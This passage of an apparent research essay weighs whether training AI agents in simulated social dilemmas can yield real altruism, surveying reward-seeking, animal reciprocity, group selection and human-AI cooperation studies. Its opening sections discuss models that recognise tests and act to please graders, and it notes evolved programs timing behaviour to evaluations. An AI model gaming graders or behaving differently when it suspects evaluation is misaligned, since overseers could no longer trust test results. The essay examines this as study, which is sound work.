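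Grading mistakes would further favor reward-seekers over altruists. If the grader in 5 of the 100 worlds accidentally rewards something that harms the partner, an altruist loses reward in those worlds and a reward-seeker does not. A designer who adds worlds for variety without checking each one may also add such mistakes.

Training might still produce general altruism. A reward-seeker has to work out what each grader rewards, which may be harder than acting on a simple concern for others, especially early in training. The earlier version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader than the later one. If a model already helps reliably before it can reason about graders, training might strengthen that disposition, and reward-seeking would then earn little extra. This is risky to rely on, since the cooperative tendencies of Piche and colleagues' models did not last once selfish play brought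 more reward. Variety in training helps prevent narrow habits, but the designer needs another way to prevent reward-seeking.

### When the model recognises the test

Cannell's plan requires that agents not know they are in a simulation. Current language models know a good deal about AI testing, and some apply that knowledge. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that had to choose between what a grader wanted and what users wanted, and recognised the choice as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

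Passing a test in a simulated world is weaker evidence that a model cares about its partners if models can recognise the simulation. Suppose half of all candidate models care about their partners and half are calculating, and 95% of the caring ones pass. If the calculating models do not recognise the simulation, perhaps only 20% of them pass, and the probability that a passing model is a caring one is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If the calculating models all recognise it and 95% of them pass too, the probability is 50%, the same as before the test. Repeating the test would not help, because the calculating models would still pass as often as the caring ones.

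Renaming the moves, as Tennant et al. and Piche et al. did, makes it harder for a model to recall the textbook answer, but it doesn't hide that the task is a small, constructed game with a table of payoffs.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different when the researcher changes the right thing:

| Change | A fixed habit | Pleasing the grader | Concern for the partner |
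|---|---|---|---|
| The usual "cooperative" move now harms the partner | The model still makes it | The model does what it thinks will score well | The model stops |
| The model comes to believe that graders reward selfishness | No change | Helping falls | Little change |
| The model believes that nobody is scoring it and the partner cannot repay | No change | No reason to help | The model still helps |

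The first change is easy to make, and Defective Coordination is already an example of it. In that case, the utilitarian model behaved as the habit explanation predicts. A better version would vary which move helps from round to round and describe the consequences in ordinary words, so that the model could not succeed by preferring one label or one position in a table.

For the second change, a researcher could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to a social dilemma. One copy of the trained model would learn that graders reward the combined score while users want high scores for themselves, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If both copies help equally, the model is not simply following the grader. It might still be following a habit, so this test needs to be combined with the first. The method also keeps the belief out of the prompt, where a model could recognise it as bait.

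The third change is the hardest to make, since the model has to believe it. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) comes close. Ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds, some in public and some anonymously, and some are told when the game will end. An agent gets back only 0.3 tokens for each token it contributes. If it gives less when it is anonymous, or when it knows it is in the last round, it was probably giving partly for reputation or repayment. But an agent that is anonymous to the other players is still visible to the experimenter, and a model that suspects there is an experimenter may keep giving for that reason.

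Training a model on false beliefs also has side effects. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Documents about helping could likewise make any model more helpful for a while, so researchers who adapt the method to altruism would have to compare the two altered copies with each other.

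## Checks against animals and people

Axelrod hoped that computer tournaments would help explain how animals and people cooperate. Eckhart Arnold, who built similar simulations for a doctoral thesis, argues in *How Models Fail* (2015) that researchers produced models of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for thirty years with practically no successful application to a real case. If that is right, the models are a poor basis for predicting how agents will behave outside a simulation.

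### Sticklebacks and trenches

The best-known attempt to apply the model concerns sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes leave the shoal and swim towards a predator, apparently to find out how dangerous it is. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski tested whether they play tit-for-tat on these trips. He gave a lone stickleback a mirror in place of a companion. At one angle the reflection kept pace with the fish, and at another it seemed to fall behind. The fish went closer to the predator when the reflection kept pace.

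Arnold found one review that cited this experiment as its only example of the "host of realistic scenarios" to which the model supposedly applies. But by the late 1990s it was clear that researchers could not collect the data needed to confirm or refute the model, and Milinski had come to largely agree. To show that two fish face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a researcher would have to know how well each fares when both approach, when both stay back, and when one goes ahead alone. If a fish is safer beside a companion than behind one, keeping pace is the selfish choice, and the fish would react to the mirrors in the same way without any reciprocity.

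In a 1997 survey of research on animal cooperation, Lee Dugatkin listed more than two dozen variants of the model. According to Arnold, none of these variants successfully applies to any case in the survey. Dugatkin suspected that much of the theory had too little connection with nature to be testable. The biologist Peter Hammerstein later added that most repeated interactions between animals are not repeated games.

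Axelrod's main example came from the First World War. On some quiet stretches of the western front, soldiers in opposing trenches avoided killing one another as long as the other side did the same. Axelrod described this as reciprocity between units that faced each other for weeks. He took the facts from the historian Tony Ashworth, who had already explained how the truces began, lasted and broke down. Arnold argues that Axelrod's model is too simple to represent the many causes Ashworth identified and adds nothing to the explanation. Even game theorists disagreed about whether the soldiers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

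### What a model can prove

One common defence of simulations is that they can prove that something is possible. Rudolf Schüßler, for example, used one to challenge sociologists who held that stable cooperation cannot arise among rational egoists. Cheats in the simulation could escape retaliation by leaving a partner at any time. Cooperators still did well, because cheats who left had to find new partners in a pool of mostly other cheats.

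Arnold replies that something logically possible may still be impossible in reality, like a perpetual motion machine. A sociologist could answer Schüßler that the program leaves out the psychology that prevents real egoists from cooperating. Arnold also thinks such proofs are too easy to produce, because a modeller who is free to change any assumption will sooner or later find almost any result. Arnold's example comes from the simulations in the thesis published as *Explaining Altruism*. In some of them, unconditional helpers survived among reciprocators and even outnumbered them. The reciprocators had driven out the defectors but were badly coordinated, so they kept punishing one another while the unconditional helpers stayed out of these feuds. Arnold called this "slip stream altruism" and later wrote that it seemed important mostly because of the catchy name.

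This reply is strong against using a possibility proof to explain a particular case, but weaker when someone claims that a result follows from selection alone. For example, a working counterexample refutes the claim that selection always eliminates altruism, whatever else is true of real animals. But Cannell's plan needs more than a counterexample, because developers would have to know how an actual system is likely to behave.

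Another defence is that a result is more credible when many models with different assumptions agree on it. Arnold accepts that robustness gives some confidence, but only as one of several conditions a model must meet before it can be applied. Arnold also argues that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fails this condition, because small changes to the payoffs or the list of strategies can change which strategy wins. The earlier results on tournaments and grids support this for claims about which strategy wins. Models do widely agree on the more general point that helpers need either some return for their help or more help than defectors receive. But models can agree because they share a mistake. Most treat helping as a ready-made move, and André and Nolfi showed with their robots how much that assumption can matter.

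Modellers also point out that every model simplifies. Arnold answers that a model may leave out a cause only if researchers can separate its effects from those of the causes the model includes. They can rarely do this for cooperation in the wild. If the aim is only to illustrate how reciprocity works, one model is enough, and Robert Trivers already did this with a single equation in 1971.

### Reciprocity in rats and starlings

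Experiments with rats give better evidence of reciprocity than the sticklebacks did, because the experimenter controls who has helped whom. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), a rat could pull a stick to move a tray towards the cage. This gave an oat flake to the rat in the next compartment and nothing to the one that pulled.

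Each of 24 female rats met four unfamiliar, unrelated partners on four consecutive days, for seven minutes each. In one version, the first three partners gave food and the last did not. In the other, only the last one gave food. On the fifth day, the rat could feed one of the four. If it remembered only how its latest partner had behaved, it would make no difference which of the four was next door.

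Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more food to the partner that had fed them than to the one that had not. They typically started pulling after 7 seconds for a past helper and after 107 seconds for a past defector. Neither how their most recent partner had behaved nor the number of days since they had met the partner had a clear effect. Rats also tended to give more to partners that had given them more.

Kettler and colleagues chose the rats that pulled most often in training as helpers and those that pulled least as defectors, so the two kinds of partner may have differed in temperament as well as in what they had done. *Reciprocity*, a review of the field, describes controls in other rat experiments that ruled out explanations such as copying, general activity and differences in how much the rats had eaten.

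The rats' training raises a further doubt. Before the test, they had completed 14 sessions in which they and a cagemate took turns feeding each other, so they had already experienced favours being returned. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* acknowledges that critics object to such training and to the artificial set-up, but adds that rats also groom one another reciprocally without training.

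*Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* reports that rats became more helpful to an unfamiliar partner after other rats had helped them. This resembles the transfer that Cannell needs, but it depends on how the rat was recently treated, so a rat that had met only defectors would carry that treatment over to a new partner as well.

Reciprocity in the wild may take much longer to detect. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 years of observations of superb starlings in Kenya. These birds live in groups of 7 to 60, and up to 16 helpers may feed the young at one nest and defend it. Of the starlings with complete life records, 73% switched between breeding and helping more than once. In most cooperatively breeding species, a bird that becomes a breeder does not go back to helping, so researchers usually assume that helpers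 cannot be repaid.

The birds helped relatives more, with helping rising by 76% when relatedness between helper and breeder increased by about 0.19. But they also often helped at the nests of non-relatives, even on days when they could have helped relatives. In 142 of the 528 pairs in which the researchers could have seen repayment, each bird helped the other at some point. After adjusting for kinship, these pairs helped at a rate 169% higher than other pairs. On average, 272 days passed between the help observed in one direction and in the other.

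A study lasting one or two seasons would have missed most of this. But the study did not test whether a starling would stop helping a partner that was prevented from returning the help, as the rat experiments in effect did. Earl and colleagues also counted a pair as reciprocal if help went both ways at any time during the study, so some of the help they compared came before any had been returned. Two birds that got on well might help each other often without either keeping track. The pattern was clearest among birds that had joined from other groups. Among males that stayed where they were born, the researchers could not separate it from the effects of kinship.

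These results count against the broad version of Arnold's case, since at least one animal follows a rule much like tit-for-tat with several partners. They are weaker evidence against the claim that nobody has explained a natural case by measuring its payoffs and fitting a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor* comes closer to such an explanation because the experimenters varied both the donor's loss and the recipient's benefit, but they did so in a laboratory. The review *Game theory in biology* calls the debate over strict reciprocity in animals unsettled and notes a growing tendency to consider other explanations.

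### Breeding whole groups

Some biologists once thought that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, because groups that showed restraint would survive while greedy groups starved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, explains in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* why this rarely works. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare also feed the cubs of unrestrained foxes. As Hamilton's rule implies, restrained foxes benefit as a type only if the spared rabbits go mainly to other restrained foxes.

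Yudkowsky describes a simulation in which altruists lose 3% of their fitness and groups made up entirely of altruists are twice as fit as entirely selfish ones. Migrants from other groups fill a fifth of the places left by deaths. Both types survive when each group has 25 members, but selfishness takes over if groups have 50 members or if altruists lose 6% of their fitness.

A breeder can create more favourable conditions than nature does. In the 1970s Michael Wade did this with flour beetles, starting each population with 16 adults and counting the adults 37 days later. He founded each new generation from the largest populations in some lines and from the smallest in others. After nine rounds, the lines bred for large populations averaged 178 beetles and the lines bred for small ones averaged 20 (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014, *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution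 of Division of Labor*). According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, selecting individual beetles had not been effective.

Yudkowsky uses the small populations as a warning. He writes that the beetles evolved to eat one another's eggs and larvae, especially the female larvae, where someone hoping for harmony would have expected them to lay fewer eggs. But in Wade's 1976 paper, only some of the small lines were more cannibalistic than unselected beetles, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Averaged over all the small lines, adults ate no more eggs or larvae than unselected adults did. The paper also does not appear to support the detail about female larvae.

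The mixed result supports Yudkowsky's general point better than uniform cannibalism would have. Wade selected for a low count regardless of how it was achieved, and different lines achieved it in different ways. Even the lines that laid fewer eggs may not have evolved anything like restraint, since a less healthy beetle also lays fewer eggs.

William Muir's work with hens shows that selecting groups can also produce good results. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Selecting the best individual layers can make the pecking worse. Suppose a bully in a cage of nine lays six more eggs than it otherwise would, while each of the other eight lays two fewer. The bully has the best record, but the cage produces ten fewer eggs.

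Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, therefore housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a unit. The results for the selected line changed as follows between the second generation and the sixth:

| Measure over a year | Second generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
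| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by less than a third. Unselected hens caged alone, where no other hen could peck them, died at a rate of 9.1%. The selected hens had therefore become about as safe in a group as unselected hens were alone, and Muir concluded that they might no longer need their beaks trimmed.

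Muir's breeding programme worked under conditions that are rare in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists the conditions that make group selection effective: small groups of close relatives, few migrants between groups, and no survivors of failed groups breeding in new ones. Muir's cagemates were at least half-sisters, so a gentle hen mostly spared birds likely to carry the same genes. The mortality figures do not show whether she would have been as gentle with unrelated hens. They also do not show whether she was concerned for her cagemates or had merely lost the urge to peck.

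Goldsby and colleagues ran a comparable breeding programme with digital organisms in Avida. An organism could perform one of five tasks, and the harder tasks made it copy itself faster. At regular intervals, the researchers compared five groups at a time and copied the one that performed the widest variety of tasks. With this selection, groups performed an average of 4.5 of the five tasks, compared with 0.8 when only individuals competed. When 5% of offspring went to other groups, the average fell to 3.0, and at 20% it fell to 2.1.

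In groups made up of several lineages, programs that did the best-rewarded tasks evolved to hold back their own reproduction, so restraint can evolve when the breeder copies whole groups. But the programs also evolved to time their tasks to the interval between comparisons, and they did worse when Goldsby and colleagues moved them to a world with a different interval. A designer who selected whole societies of AI agents for high scores could likewise get agents that really cooperate but also time their behavior to the evaluations.

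### People on networks

The grid models predict that cooperators will do better when everyone keeps the same few neighbours, and researchers can test this on people. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 1,229 people play the game over two computer networks. On one, 625 people each had four neighbours, as on a grid. On the other, 604 people each had between 2 and 16, because some simulations had suggested that well-connected cooperators would encourage the rest to cooperate.

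In each round, a player chose one action towards all neighbours. Cooperation declined to about the same level on both networks, and it was no higher than when everyone got new neighbours each round. The players did not copy whichever neighbour had earned most, as simulated players do. They were more likely to cooperate if many neighbours had just cooperated, and if they had done so themselves.

Two years later, Rand and colleagues found an effect in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They varied the benefit b that a cooperator gave each neighbour, the cost c per neighbour, and the number of neighbours k. Cooperation stayed high when

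b/c > k

and declined when the ratio was lower or when the program reshuffled the neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, people with two neighbours should keep cooperating and people with four should not. Theorists had derived this rule for the death-birth updating described earlier. With four neighbours, the rule happens to give the same threshold, b > 4c, as the two-by-two cluster in the earlier grid example.

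The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that the 2012 game offered too little benefit for the number of neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. A player facing a cooperator could therefore give up 3 points to give the other player 7, a ratio of about 2.3, well below four.

However, cooperating with a defector took nothing from the player in that game, so a single ratio does not describe it. A more general form of the rule covers such games. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating with a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator and P for mutual defection, it favours cooperators when

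(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P.

With four neighbours, the left side is 5 × 7 = 35 and the right side is 3 × 10 = 30. By this calculation, cooperation should have succeeded on the 2012 grid, so the payoffs alone may not explain why it failed.

The way people choose probably explains some of the difference. People who mainly respond to how much cooperation they see will not copy a thriving cluster the way simulated players do. They can still sustain cooperation if they have few neighbours and a lot to gain, because withholding help from a defector also harms their other neighbours. Someone with two neighbours harms only one bystander this way, but someone with more neighbours harms more. If so, Rand and colleagues confirmed the rule's prediction but not the mechanism behind it. A designer could not safely assume that the rule would hold for agents that choose differently from both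 people and simulated players.

### People with AI partners

Cannell's plan would eventually place trained agents among people, who may treat them differently than they treat each other. Karpus and colleagues tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), which reports nine experiments in which people played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they cooperated less in return and were more willing to take advantage of it than of a person.

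An AI's label can affect how people treat it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2025), Bazazi and colleagues had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given various genders. The players exploited female-labelled AI partners more than female-labelled human ones, and distrusted male-labelled AI partners more than male-labelled human ones. People who are considerate towards one another may therefore still exploit a generous machine, and simulated partners that treat every agent alike would not reveal this, so a test of resistance to exploiters should include ordinary people.

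People may remain reluctant to cooperate with a machine even after it has cooperated with them. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot. They told some players the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners believed they were playing with a person. Players who knew their partner was a bot cooperated less, and they did not overcome this initial bias even after many rounds with a cooperative bot.

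The bots did not need to care about anyone to achieve this, because they ran an algorithm designed to do well in repeated games. People in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment likewise gained from AI agents that did not intend to help them.
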